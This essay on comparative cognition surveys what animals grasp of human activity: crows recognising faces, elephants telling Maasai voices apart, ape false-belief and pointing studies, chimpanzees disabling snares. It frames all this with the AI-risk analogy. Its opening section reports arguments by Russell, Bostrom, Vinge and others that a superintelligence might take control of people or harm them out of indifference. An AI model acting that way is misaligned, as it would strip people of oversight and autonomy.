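# What Animals Understand of Human Activity, and What That Says About People and Superintelligence

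## The comparison and what it means to understand human activity

People have changed the habitats of most other species, and those species seem to understand little of what people are doing or why. Writers on artificial intelligence suggest that a machine far more intelligent than any person might relate to people roughly as people relate to gorillas or ants, and might remake the world in ways people could not understand. How good this comparison is depends partly on facts about animals, which come mostly from comparative cognition, the study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and reason.

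A regional government wants a shorter journey between two towns, so it builds a road through a forest. Surveyors mark the route with tape and paint, machines fell the trees, crews lay gravel and asphalt, and traffic follows for decades. A deer living nearby hears the saws and smells the diesel, and after some weeks it may stop running from the trucks. A crow finds dead animals on the verge. A salamander that walks to the same pond every spring now has to cross the asphalt, and the ant colony under the route is destroyed in an afternoon. As far as anyone can tell, none of these animals knows that the government wanted a shorter journey. The deer does know something about the road, but it is hard to say what.

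### Three claims about AI

Superintelligence here means an AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every kind of thinking. This is close to the definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in his late-1990s paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?*. His definition includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a program that surpasses people only at chess does not qualify.

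Writers use animals to support three claims about such a machine, often without separating them. One claim, about power, is that the more intelligent party decides what happens to the other. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave this worry its usual name, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). He points out that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have only the future people allow them. The problem is whether people can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines. Bostrom had already used the same comparison in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of the book, the fate of gorillas depends more on people than on gorillas, and the fate of people would come to depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence.

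The idea is much older than either book. Russell traces it to Samuel Butler's 1872 novel *Erewhon*, in which one party warns that people will end up ranking no higher compared with their machines than farm animals do compared with people. Alan Turing cited the novel in a 1951 lecture, in which he said that people could expect machines to take control at some stage.

Another claim is that the stronger party harms the weaker one out of indifference, without any wish to, because the weaker one is in the way. Stephen Hawking used ants as his example in answers to the public that the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015) collected. A person in charge of a hydroelectric project has nothing against ants, he said, but if there is an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants." Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the same claim in a short film that *The Guardian*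 released in November 2023. People love animals, he said, but do not ask their permission to build a highway between two cities. He thought relations between people and fully autonomous AI would be like that by default.

The most important claim for the question of understanding is that the weaker party cannot make sense of what the stronger one is doing. Russell found a version of it from 1847, when the editor of a religious journal worried that calculating machines might "grind out ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind". The modern statement is in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper that the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge wrote for a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to open a period as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals. He reported that fellow novelists who tried to imagine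 it felt "an opaque wall across the future". He also distinguished a human-like mind running very fast, which he called weak superhumanity, from a different and better kind of mind. To show that speed alone is not enough, he asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

Tim Urban's popular blog essay *The AI Revolution* (2015) makes the same distinction with a chimpanzee. A chimpanzee can become familiar with a skyscraper, Urban writes, but it will never understand that people built it, because in its world anything so large is part of nature. He pictures biological intelligence as a staircase and argues that people could not understand what a machine two steps above them did, "even if the machine tried to explain it to us". His earlier Wait But Why essay about aliens, *The Fermi Paradox* (2014), quotes the physicist Michio Kaku, who asked whether ants in an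 anthill beside a ten-lane highway under construction could understand the builders' technology or intentions.

Vinge's dog and Urban's chimpanzee are illustrations rather than research findings. They may well be right, but evidence of what chimpanzees understand about buildings has to come from other sources.

It is also worth seeing how far the claims come apart. In a talk two years before his book, Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, joked that the gorillas had held a meeting about whether producing humans was a good idea, and had concluded that it was a terrible one. The gorillas in the joke understand their position perfectly well and it does them no good, so the power claim can be true where the incomprehension claim is false. The same goes for indifference. Villagers whose valley is about to become a reservoir usually know exactly what a dam is. In the other direction,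 a dog at the vet's understands almost nothing of what is happening and is in good hands. Vinge allowed for something like this too: the best that unaltered people could hope for, he thought, was kind treatment, perhaps with the appearance of still being in charge. Evidence about what animals understand therefore bears directly on the incomprehension claim and only indirectly on the other two. (Whether the step from animals to AI is a sound one is a separate matter, with its own premises and critics.)

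### Five grades of understanding

"Understand" is too vague a word here because it could mean any of five things an animal might do with a human activity. An experiment that provides evidence about one may provide none about the others.

| Grade | What it takes | At the road |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the activity | Registering that something is going on | Hearing engines, smelling fuel, seeing the gap in the trees |
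| Telling its kinds apart | Responding differently to different human activities | Treating a truck, a hiker and a hunter as different things |
| Predicting it | Anticipating what comes next | Expecting vehicles to stay on the asphalt, and to be fewer at night |
| Knowing how it works | Knowing what produces the effect, well enough to predict what a change would do | Knowing that a loaded truck takes longer to stop, or that the road exists because people laid it |
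| Knowing what it is for | Knowing the aim behind the activity | Knowing that the road shortens the journey between two towns |

Even detection can be hard. The deer hears a chainsaw at once, but for years it will have no sign that its side of the forest may now be too small to support a herd. Most of the practical benefit comes from prediction, since an animal that crosses only in the gaps between trucks stays alive even if it doesn't understand what a truck is.

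How hard the top grade is to reach depends heavily on the activity. To know what a road is for, an animal would need some notion of towns and travel, and to know why this road went through this valley, it would also need notions of budgets and elections. Other human purposes take much less to understand. A cow that sees a farmer carry a bucket towards the trough may have a fair idea of what the trip is for without any idea of where the feed came from. So the grades don't always come in order, and an animal can sometimes reach the fifth without the fourth.

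Kaku's two questions about the ants belong to the top two grades, the one about technology to the fourth and the one about intentions to the fifth. Urban's skyscraper example also belongs to the fourth. Evidence that a chimpanzee was excellent at recognising and predicting people would therefore not weaken the incomprehension claim as these writers put it.

### One behaviour, several explanations

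Suppose the deer steps back from the verge whenever a truck approaches. It may have inherited a tendency to shy away from anything large and fast, and so would have done the same on the first day. It may have learned that the sound of an engine goes with a frightening blast of air. Or it may know that a heavy object moving at that speed will injure whatever it hits. An observer at the roadside would see the same behavior in each case. In a line from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call say that "the exact same behavior may be underlain by very different cognitive mechanisms".

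The second explanation is associative learning, which means learning that one event goes with another without knowing why. Its two common forms are classical and operant conditioning. In classical conditioning, an animal comes to respond to a signal because something else has regularly followed it, as Pavlov's dogs came to salivate at a bell that preceded food. In operant conditioning, an animal's actions become more or less frequent depending on their results. A cat shut in a puzzle box tries many things until one opens the door, and over repeated trials it gets to that action faster. The third explanation is causal understanding, which means knowing what produces an effect well enough to predict what happens when the setup changes. An animal that has learned a pairing and an animal that knows the cause will do the same thing while the setup stays the same, but they should behave differently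 when it changes.

Crows drop nuts onto roads and eat what cracks. They may be using cars as nutcrackers, as some people have concluded, or they may just be dropping nuts on a hard surface, as they may have done long before there were cars. One way to tell is to compare what crows do when a car is coming with what they do when the road is empty, while allowing for season, time of day and distance from nut trees. *Crows Do Not Use Automobiles as Nutcrackers*, by Daniel Cristol and colleagues (1997), reports this comparison and concludes that the cars made no difference. If they had, researchers would still have needed to find out whether the crows knew that the weight of the tyre cracked the nuts or had only learned that nuts left near cars turn into food. Testing the crows with a row of parked cars might have helped to settle this.

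The British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan worried about the same thing in the 1890s. His fox terrier, Tony, let himself out of the garden by putting his head under the latch of the gate and lifting it. Morgan said that Tony had perhaps only come to connect that spot on the gate with getting out to the street, even though he looked as if he knew how a latch works. Cases like this led Morgan to the rule known as Morgan's Canon, that we should never explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) sets out the rule and the objections to it. One could test Tony by refitting the latch to open downwards and letting him watch it move. A dog that understood the latch ought to try something new fairly soon, while a dog with only the habit would keep pushing up.

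The most famous changed setup in the field tested Clever Hans, a horse that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Wilhelm von Osten, a retired schoolteacher, exhibited him in Berlin in the early 1900s. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none, and Hans could answer strangers when von Osten was not there. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask questions they could not answer themselves, and the horse's accuracy collapsed. It also collapsed when blinkers kept Hans from seeing the questioner. Pfungst eventually worked out that people, without realizing it, bent forward very slightly after asking a question, to watch the hoof, and straightened slightly when the count reached the right number. Hans began tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second.

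Hans only appeared to do arithmetic, with no intent to deceive, but he was remarkably good at observing people. He picked up a signal that the experts had missed even though they were looking for that kind of signal. He told it apart from the questioners' other movements and correctly predicted that stopping when he saw it would bring a reward. Nothing in Pfungst's results suggests that Hans knew the people were asking about numbers.

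Changing the setup does not settle every argument. Philosophers and scientists cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on methods point out that someone can nearly always construct an associative explanation after the fact, whatever the animal did, and that an explanation is not more likely to be true just because it is simpler. Denying an animal an ability it has is as much a mistake as crediting it with one it lacks. Both explanations can also be true, because an animal might learn by association the information it then uses to reason about causes. Alex Taylor and colleagues propose looking at the whole pattern of an animal's performance, including its errors, rather than only at whether it succeeds. Errors were informative in Hans's case because they depended on what the questioner knew, whereas a horse doing sums should have made more of them on the harder sums.

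Field studies are good at showing what wild animals do around people but much weaker on why they do it, because researchers can't easily rearrange a highway the way they can a puzzle box. Most of what we know about the fourth grade comes from captive animals, which have had far more contact with human objects than their wild relatives.

### Why there is no single answer

An animal can rank high on one grade and low on the next because natural selection and learning both reward getting the right result, which may not require both. A deer that waits for a gap in traffic would survive as well as one that also understood engines, so deer are under no particular pressure to understand them.

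An animal can also do badly on a test because the test doesn't suit it. In the mirror test, researchers put a mark on an animal's head and watch whether it uses a mirror to inspect the mark. Dogs fail this test, but in a version that uses scent, they spend less time sniffing their own urine than that of other dogs, which suggests that they recognise themselves by smell. The cleaner wrasse, a small fish, passes the mirror test, perhaps because the experimenters made the mark look like the parasites it picks off other fish for food. Similarly, an animal that ignores road signs and reflective posts may be paying close attention to something else about the road.

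Partly for such reasons, researchers in comparative cognition mostly avoid asking which species is smarter, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals explains. They prefer to ask how an animal does a particular thing. Urban's staircase, with each creature on its own step, does not fit this approach well. A chimpanzee called Ayumu beat human subjects at a working-memory task in both speed and accuracy, and it is hard to say which step that puts him on. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, accepts that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, but replies that this is "cold comfort" to them because they survive only by human permission. This seems right as a defence of the power claim, but it supports the incomprehension claim less well, because that claim depends a good deal on which abilities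 the weaker party has and which it lacks.

People do not fully understand the road either, which supports the philosopher Cameron Buckner's complaint that researchers measure animals against an inflated picture of human thinking. Most drivers could not explain how the brakes work or why the planners chose this valley instead of the next one, but they could ask someone and follow at least part of the answer.

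## How animals recognise people and read their intentions

For most wild animals, the human activity that matters from day to day is a single person walking towards them. Some people feed animals, some shoot them, and most do neither. An animal that can tell these people apart can avoid the dangerous ones without losing feeding time by running from everyone, so it is unsurprising that many animals have become good at it. Whether any of them also works out what a person wants or knows is much more controversial. Psychologists have argued about this since 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether the chimpanzee has a "theory of mind". Theory of mind, also called mental-state attribution, means treating another agent as having goals, perceptions, knowledge or beliefs.

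### Faces

In 2006 John Marzluff, who studies crows at the University of Washington, put on a rubber caveman mask, netted seven crows on the Seattle campus, ringed them and let them go. Other people could then wear the mask, which let him test whether crows responded to the face rather than to things like clothes or gait. High Country News' *The crow knows your nose* reports that researchers and volunteers walked set routes across the campus without bothering any crows, wearing either the caveman mask or, as a control, a Dick Cheney mask. The crows scolded the caveman much more than they had before the trapping, even when the wearer added a hat or turned the mask upside down.

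Crows trapped by someone wearing a mask still recognised its face at least 2.7 years later, as Marzluff, Walls and colleagues (2010) reported in *Lasting recognition of threatening people by wild American crows*. On one walk in the mask, Marzluff met 53 crows and 47 of them scolded him, according to the University of Washington's *Crows hold grudges against individual humans for up to 17 years*. He had trapped only seven, so most of the others must have learned about the mask by watching the trapping or from other crows.

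The crows also made mistakes. A few scolded the Cheney mask, Marzluff told The New York Times for *If you think you can hold a grudge, consider the crow* (2024). Crows also mobbed a person who wore no mask, only a hat that they had previously seen with the dangerous mask. Goumas, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Animal Cognition in Human-Wildlife Interactions*, take this to mean that crows may sometimes respond to whatever is most conspicuous rather than to the face. In Vancouver, crows dive-bombed several women with long blond hair one summer. One of the women wondered whether the birds had a grievance against somebody else with fair hair, but nobody knows whether she was right.

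*Crows react to threats in human-like way* (University of Washington, 2012) describes how Marzluff's group also scanned the brains of 12 wild adult male crows. People wearing a threatening mask had caught the birds, and people wearing a different, "caring" mask had fed them in captivity. Seeing either mask activated a part of the forebrain involved in memory and learning, but the threatening one produced more activity in parts of the amygdala and thalamus, areas related to fear. This is roughly what one would expect if the crows had learned to associate a certain face with a bad experience, which they could do without having any view about why people had caught them.

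Crows have large brains for their size, but animals less known for their intelligence can also tell people apart. Goumas and colleagues describe an experiment in a city park in which one person chased feral pigeons away from food and another let them eat. The pigeons kept avoiding the hostile person after the two had swapped coats and places. Honeybees can learn to pick out a photograph of one human face from others. On King George Island in Antarctica, where people arrived only recently, a researcher repeatedly approached the nests of skuas, which are large seabirds. On the fourth visit he brought a stranger in identical clothes, and the two walked off in opposite directions. All seven pairs of skuas chased the researcher. Animals evidently don't need a long history with people to tell them apart, and the skuas may be using an ability that evolved for recognising other skuas.

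Some researchers doubt that this is full individual recognition. A bird that picks the right one of two people may be responding to a feature, such as a heavy jaw, that thousands of other people share. One stricter test pairs the sight of one familiar individual with the voice of another and checks whether the animal seems surprised. Lions pass this test with other lions. Goumas and colleagues knew of no wild animal that had passed it with people, and thought few would know any person well enough to be tested.

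### Kinds of people

When an animal meets a person it doesn't recognise, it helps to know which kinds of people are dangerous. The best evidence that wild animals know this comes from elephants in Amboseli National Park in Kenya. Maasai herders there compete with elephants for water and grazing, and sometimes spear them, particularly after an elephant has killed someone. Kamba men, who mostly farm, are not usually a threat inside the park. Earlier experiments found that elephants moved faster and further away from cloth worn by Maasai men than from cloth worn by Kamba men. The elephants were also more aggressive towards red cloth, which Maasai often wear, than towards white.

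McComb, Shannon and colleagues (2014), in *Elephants can determine ethnicity, gender, and age from acoustic cues*, tested voices alone. They recorded 35 volunteers pointing out approaching elephants in their first languages, then played the recordings from a loudspeaker hidden behind palm leaves, 50 metres from an elephant family. They made 142 playbacks to 47 families, leaving at least a week between playbacks to the same family. Elephants were more likely to bunch together defensively and smell the air when they heard a Maasai man than when they heard a Kamba man. They were also more likely to retreat from the voices of Maasai men than from those of Maasai boys or of Maasai women, who take no part in spearing elephants.

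The researchers then altered the pitch and resonance of the recordings so that men sounded like women and women like men, but the elephants still responded to the speaker's real sex. People rely heavily on these cues to tell a man's voice from a woman's. Elephants seem to use something else, perhaps intonation or breathiness, although nobody has yet established what.

The elephants also responded differently to people than to lions. When the same researchers had played lion roars in earlier work, elephants often advanced on the loudspeaker as a group. They did this only once in 32 playbacks of Maasai men. They were also quieter, calling aloud after 10% of the human playbacks compared with 67% of the lion ones. This behaviour suits the danger, since charging can drive off lions but works poorly against men with spears. It is unclear whether the elephants know why it does. In the cloth experiments,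 elephants that Maasai had never hunted reacted much like those that had been hunted, which suggests that they learned from the rest of the herd. A young elephant could learn this way to bunch up at the sound of Maasai without learning about spears.

Woolly monkeys in the Ecuadorian Amazon make a similar distinction by sight. When researchers dressed and behaved as hunters, the monkeys went quiet, hid and moved away. Their reactions were mixed when the researchers posed as scientists or as people gathering from the forest floor. The hunters differed from the others both in what they carried and in how they moved, so the experiment can't show which of these the monkeys noticed.

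Other animals seem to make no such distinctions, or at least do not act on them. Zanette, Frizzelle and colleagues (2023), in *Fear of the human "super predator" pervades the South African savanna*, set up automatic cameras with loudspeakers at 21 waterholes in private reserves next to Kruger National Park. Each time an animal triggered a camera, a speaker about ten metres away played ten seconds of people talking calmly in local languages, lions snarling, dogs barking, gunshots or birds. They recorded 4,238 independent trials over six weeks in the dry season.

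Animals were twice as likely to run from the human voices as from the lion sounds, and they left the water in 40% less time. Of the 19 species or groups of species, 18 either ran more often from people or left sooner. Elephants ran more often on hearing lions, but often to form a defensive group or attack the loudspeaker. They left faster when they heard people.

Surprisingly, recordings of dogs and gunshots, which are associated with hunting in that area, frightened animals less than recordings of ordinary conversation did. Zanette and colleagues infer that animals recognise people as the real danger and treat dogs and guns as lesser signs of it. This may be right, but the speakers played every sound at 60 decibels, about the level of normal speech. At that volume, a voice is close, while a gunshot is presumably far away. An animal that had learned about both sounds separately, and knew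 nothing of how they are connected, could therefore be sensible to run from the voice.

A giraffe that runs from both tourists and poachers may still be able to tell them apart. Running from a tourist means missing a drink, but staying near a poacher can be fatal, so an animal may be safer running from everyone even if it knows who is dangerous.

### Where a person is looking

To anticipate what a person will do, an animal needs more immediate cues than the person's identity, such as where the person is looking. Many wild species flee sooner, or take longer to come to food, when a person is looking at them than when the person looks away. Some attend only to the head. In one experiment, house sparrows tried to escape when the researcher's head faced them, wherever his eyes pointed. American crows, starlings and American robins, however, seem to attend to the eyes. Asian elephants use both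 the body and the face to judge whether a person is attending to them, according to *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) recognise human visual attention* (2025). Some animals also follow a person's gaze, and domestication may not be necessary for this. *Humans in an Animal's World* (Nawroth, Baciadonna and Emery, 2021) reports experiments in which both domestic and non-domestic hoofed animals did so.

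An animal that reacts to a stare may not know it is being watched. It might simply find eyes pointing its way unpleasant, or have learned that a stare often comes before an attack. One experiment tried to rule out these explanations with green bee-eaters, which nest in holes. A researcher stood either where he could see both the bird on its perch and the nest, or where he could see only the bird. The bee-eaters went to the nest sooner and more often when he could not see it, which suggests that they worked out what he could see. But he kept his eyes on the bird, so when there was no obstacle near the nest, the bird had to fly the whole way under his gaze, and it may just have disliked that. Goumas and colleagues suggest that the researcher should have stared at the nest throughout and timed how long the bird took to leave its perch.

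### The case for behaviour readers

The bee-eater problem is an example of a general one that the American psychologist Daniel Povinelli has raised for decades. In the 1990s he and Timothy Eddy let young chimpanzees choose between two people to beg from, only one of whom could see them. When the other person had her back turned, the chimpanzees usually begged from the one who could see them. When she faced them with a bucket over her head, they begged from her about as often as from the person who could see. Povinelli concluded that they had learned to tell people's fronts from their backs but had learned nothing about seeing.

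Apes did much better in later experiments, in which they competed for food instead of begging for it. A low-ranking chimpanzee tends to go for food that a dominant one cannot see. But Povinelli's argument applies even when apes succeed, because nobody observes a mental state directly. An ape that decides a woman can see a banana must do so from something visible, such as open eyes and a body turned towards the banana. It could therefore predict what she will do without thinking about seeing at all, by using the rule that people with open eyes who face a banana tend to go for it. An ape with this rule would do the same thing as an ape with the concept of seeing in nearly every experiment. Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic, read people's behaviour in this way.

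This is the same difference between associative learning and causal understanding that arose with latches, now applied to people. In principle, experimenters can tell them apart in the same way, by changing the setup so that the rule and the concept lead to different behaviour. This is much harder with minds, because the animal still has to learn about any change through something it can observe.

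### What a person is trying to do

Goals are the least controversial of the mental states that researchers have looked for in animals. In the best-known experiment, published by Josep Call and colleagues in 2004, a person passed food to chimpanzees through a hole in a transparent panel. Sometimes he was unwilling to give a chimpanzee a grape, and teased it by holding the grape out and pulling it back. Other times he was unable to, and kept dropping the grape clumsily. The chimpanzees got no grape in either case. But without being trained to, they did more to get his attention and left sooner when he was unwilling than when he was unable.

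A chimpanzee that only reads behaviour could perhaps tell teasing from fumbling, since the two look different and a captive chimpanzee has seen plenty of both. An experiment in *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* deals with this objection better, because the person's movement is the same in both conditions. He sits giving a chimpanzee food from one bucket, while a second bucket of food stands a few metres away. He then gets up and turns towards the second bucket, and chimpanzees usually hurry over there ahead of him. In the other condition, just before he gets up, a walkie-talkie goes off in the direction of the second bucket, or a colleague throws him a clipboard that lands short. The chimpanzees then stay where they are for longer, apparently because they expect him to fetch the clipboard and come back.

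Chimpanzees have probably learned that people pick up things that fall, and this could explain the clipboard result without supposing that they understand goals. But each new experiment needs another rule of this kind, whereas supposing that chimpanzees understand the person wants the clipboard explains the result without a special rule. This is an argument from convenience, and it would be stronger if apes were more consistent. In another laboratory test, chimpanzees begged for food from people who plainly couldn't use their limbs to provide it, and did not improve with practice. Asian elephants showed no preference between a cooperative person and an uncooperative one, although Nawroth and colleagues mention that the sample was small and that the task may have suited elephants poorly.

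Pointing should be easy for animals to read, because the person is trying to help. In the usual test, someone hides food under one of two cups and points to the right one. In 2002 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that dogs used such hints better than apes did, and that puppies a few weeks old could use them while wolves raised by people could not. They attributed this to domestication. David Leavens and others have objected that the comparison was unfair to the apes, which had grown up in institutions and often sat behind mesh or glass, while the dogs were family pets tested in an ordinary room.

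Even if dogs do follow pointing better than apes, this does not show that they understand it as an attempt to tell them something. A dog can do well if it has learned, or naturally tends to assume, that food is where human hands go. The apes' poor results are also hard to interpret, because apes in these tests rarely have reason to expect a person to show them where food is, and this may be why they do badly.

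### What a person knows or believes

Beliefs, particularly false ones, are the hardest thing for an animal to read, because it has to keep track of both how the world is and how somebody else thinks it is. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* describes the classic test for children, in which a doll called Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes for a walk. Anne then moves the marble to her own box, and the child is asked where Sally will look for it. Children usually answer correctly only after the age of four. For years, apes failed every version of the test that required them to make a choice, such as picking a container.

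Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*, therefore used a test that demanded less of the apes. They showed apes short films and tracked their eyes, assuming that an ape looks towards where it expects something to happen. The films featured a man and a person in a King Kong costume, which was new to the apes and held their attention. In one film, King Kong hides in one of two haystacks while the man watches. The man leaves, King Kong moves to the other haystack and then leaves the scene, and the man returns with a stick to look for him. He walks down the middle, and neither his gaze nor his gait shows which haystack he will choose. In the other film, King Kong steals a stone and hides it in one of two boxes.

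The design rules out several shortcuts. In half of the films, the man sees the object move from one hiding place to the other and misses only its final removal, so an ape can't succeed by always looking at the first place or always at the last. Nor can it succeed by looking where the object really is, because King Kong or the stone is gone by the end.

Forty chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans saw the haystack film. Ten looked at neither haystack at the critical moment. Of the other 30, 20 looked first at the one where the man wrongly believed King Kong to be, which is suggestive but could plausibly be chance (p = 0.098). The result was clearer for the film with the boxes, where 17 of the 22 apes that looked at either box looked first at the right one (p = 0.016). It was stronger still when the results from both films were combined for the 29 apes that saw both (p = 0.001). The three species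 did not differ.

Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that apes would behave this way if they followed the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. An ape using that rule would need to remember what the man had seen, but would not need to understand that he held a false belief. The films, in which men chased King Kong, were too strange for an ape to have learned the rule from similar scenes, but it could have learned the rule from ordinary life and applied it here.

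Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, tried to close this gap with an idea that Povinelli and other sceptics had proposed. Each ape first explored a new kind of barrier up close. Some apes could see through theirs and others could not, though both versions looked the same from a distance. Then the apes watched a film in which a man went behind such a barrier while somebody moved the object he wanted. Nothing in the film showed whether he could see through it. The apes that knew the barrier as opaque expected him to search in the old place, so they seem to have used their own experience of the barrier to work out what he could see. A rule about open eyes and body position would not produce this result, because the man's eyes and body were the same for all the apes.

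This is the best evidence so far against the behaviour-reading account, but it isn't conclusive. An ape might have learned, without thinking about minds at all, that nobody, itself included, can attend to things on the far side of that particular barrier. But such a rule would function much like a concept of seeing. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* (2024) reports that dogs, in a comparable test, failed to apply what they had learned about a barrier to somebody else's view.

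The record of replications is mixed. *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) reported a positive result with a different method, in which apes helped a person with a container instead of watching a film. Two early attempts with monkeys failed, and a later one with macaques succeeded. Much of the ape work comes from overlapping groups of researchers, which is hard to avoid because so few places keep apes. A more worrying problem is that the eye-tracking method has replicated poorly with people. In 2018, Louisa Kulke and colleagues tried to repeat four influential anticipatory-looking experiments. Only one replicated reliably, and it too failed once they had removed some flaws in its design. If the method is unreliable with people, who certainly attribute beliefs, a positive result with 22 apes deserves some caution.

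### Three bonobos and an argument

It would be more convincing if apes acted on what a person did not know, instead of only looking at the right haystack. Wild chimpanzees seem to act on what others do not know, since they give more warning calls about a snake when those nearby have not noticed it, although excitement might explain some of the difference.

*Context-sensitive adjustment of pointing in great apes* (Tauzin, Bohn and colleagues, 2020) found that apes adjusted their pointing to the position of food but not to what the person watching them knew. The researchers hid food under two cups, one behind the other, so that an ape could make its request clearer by pointing from the side. In half of the trials, a second person, who hadn't hidden the food, took over as the ape's audience.

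Five years later, Townrow and Krupenye (2025) got the opposite result in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*. They tested three captive males, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco. Each bonobo sat across a table from a partner while a second person put food under one of three cups. In every test trial, a barrier stood between the partner and the cups, either solid or with a window. After the barrier came away, the partner waited ten seconds, looked over the cups and wondered aloud where the food was. If the partner found the food, the bonobo got it.

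Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind. They pointed faster and more often when the partner had not seen the food go under the cup. When the partner had watched through a window, the odds of pointing were less than a third as high. They also pointed accurately. In a further test with only Nyota, he pointed much less when nobody was opposite him, so he was not simply reaching for the food. Catherine Crockford, who led the snake study, told Michigan Public (2025) that the effect appeared in at least two of the three animals.

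Within months, two objections appeared in the same journal. In *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, Royka and Santos (2025) describe a prisoner chained up in a witch's dungeon, with the key lying outside the window. If a stranger passed, the prisoner would bang on the glass and point at the key without having any opinion about what the stranger knew. Likewise, a bonobo may relax when it recognises that its partner knows where the food is. In all other cases, it may have no idea what he will do and point to be on the safe side. To attribute ignorance, it would need to expect something of an ignorant partner. For example, it should be surprised if he found the food on his first try among 50 hiding places.

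In *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, Tauzin (2025) offers a simpler explanation. Before and during the test, the bonobos had many practice trials in which the partner saw the food go under the cup and found it without help. The trials with a window were similar, so the bonobos may just have carried on sitting still. A partner who hadn't seen where the food went would find it only one time in three unless the bonobo pointed, so the bonobos had a good reason to learn to point.

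Some details fit poorly with Tauzin's account. Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned over the course of the experiment. The trials with a window also differed from practice, because they had a barrier and a ten-second wait. To treat these trials like practice, the bonobos must have noticed that the partner could watch the food going under the cup, which is at least a basic form of the ability the experimenters were looking for. Royka and Santos's objection is harder to answer. In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment alone cannot rule it out, and they support the proposed test. On present evidence, apes keep track of what a person has and has not seen, and they use that information. Whether they have a concept of ignorance or false belief is an open question, and a study of three bonobos with a great deal of experience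 of people was unlikely to settle it for apes in general.

### One act at a time

The dispute matters less for anticipating people than one might expect, because an ape with a good rule about where people search and an ape with a concept of belief will both look at the right box. In terms of the five grades, elephants and woolly monkeys can tell kinds of people apart, and apes can predict what a person is about to do, sometimes in situations they have never met. There is also a fair case that apes reach a modest form of the highest grade, knowing what an activity is for. A chimpanzee that stays put because the man is only fetching his clipboard has some grasp of why he stood up. These experiments hardly test whether animals know how something works, and different tests are needed to show whether animals regard people as the causes of events at all.

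But the purposes in these experiments are immediate. The man wants the stone, and within seconds he will reach for a box. A chimpanzee might also be able to tell that a surveyor tying tape round a tree wants the tape there. His reason for wanting it there depends on a plan for a road, which somebody else made in an office years ago. Hundreds of people will each carry out part of that plan, and many of them could not explain all of it. The man who spreads the gravel may mainly want his wages. An animal could correctly read what each of these people was trying to do and still not know that there was going to be a road.

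## What animals grasp of how human devices work

An animal that finds a snare after the hunter has gone home can't recognise a face or read anyone's movements. It can examine only a loop of wire and whatever holds the wire in place. Many human devices work with nobody in sight. To cope with one that is new or has changed, an animal would need the fourth grade of understanding, which is knowing how the device works. The evidence that animals have this understanding is much weaker than the evidence that they can read people, and some researchers doubt that it is evidence at all.

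### Snares

A snare is an anchored noose. The simplest kind is tied to a tree or post, and an animal that puts its neck or foot through the noose tightens it by pulling. In the sprung kind, the hunter bends a sapling over and holds it down with a stick or some other catch. When an animal dislodges the catch, the sapling springs back and jerks the noose tight. Hunters can make a snare larger or stronger to suit the animal they want, but it will also catch other animals of about that size. *Snaring and wildlife wastage in Africa* (Denny, Coad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hunters probably set more than 40 million snares a year in Central Africa alone.

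Villagers in Bossou, Guinea, set wire snares for cane rats and other small animals, and a small community of chimpanzees lives in the surrounding forest. *Deactivation of snares by wild chimpanzees* (Ohashi and Matsuzawa, 2011) reports six attempts by the chimpanzees to break a snare, two of them successful. Five males took part, from juveniles to adults. Gizmodo's *Chimpanzees are learning how to outwit human hunters*, which counts all six attempts as successes, describes one chimpanzee shaking a snare until it broke and a juvenile untying the ropes while adults were with him.

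*A Wild Chimpanzee Uses a Stick to Disable a Snare at Bossou* (Sugiyama and Humle, 2011) describes another attempt, from August 2005. Despite the title, the snare stayed intact. Yolo, the 14-year-old alpha male, barked loudly, and the five females and juveniles with him froze and looked where he was looking. Leaves covered the snare's wire, so only a bent sapling and a plastic cord were visible. Yolo approached slowly, picked up a dead branch about 30 centimetres long, and slapped the ground and stirred the leaves with it, screaming. The branch was too short to reach the wire. After two minutes one of the researchers' guides came closer for a better look, and Yolo gave up and walked away. Older males at Bossou usually tackle snares by hand, and some push on the bent sapling to set the snare off. The researchers never saw Yolo or any other chimpanzee try a stick on a snare again.

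Yolo evidently recognised a snare from its visible parts and expected danger from a hidden one. He may also have known that the danger was in the leaves rather than the sapling, since he poked the leaves. But chimpanzees also brandish sticks at snakes and predators, so he may have been treating the snare as a kind of animal. The successes at Bossou may not show an understanding of snares either. A frightened chimpanzee might shake a suspicious sapling without any idea of what shaking would do, and then learn that it sometimes makes the snare go slack.

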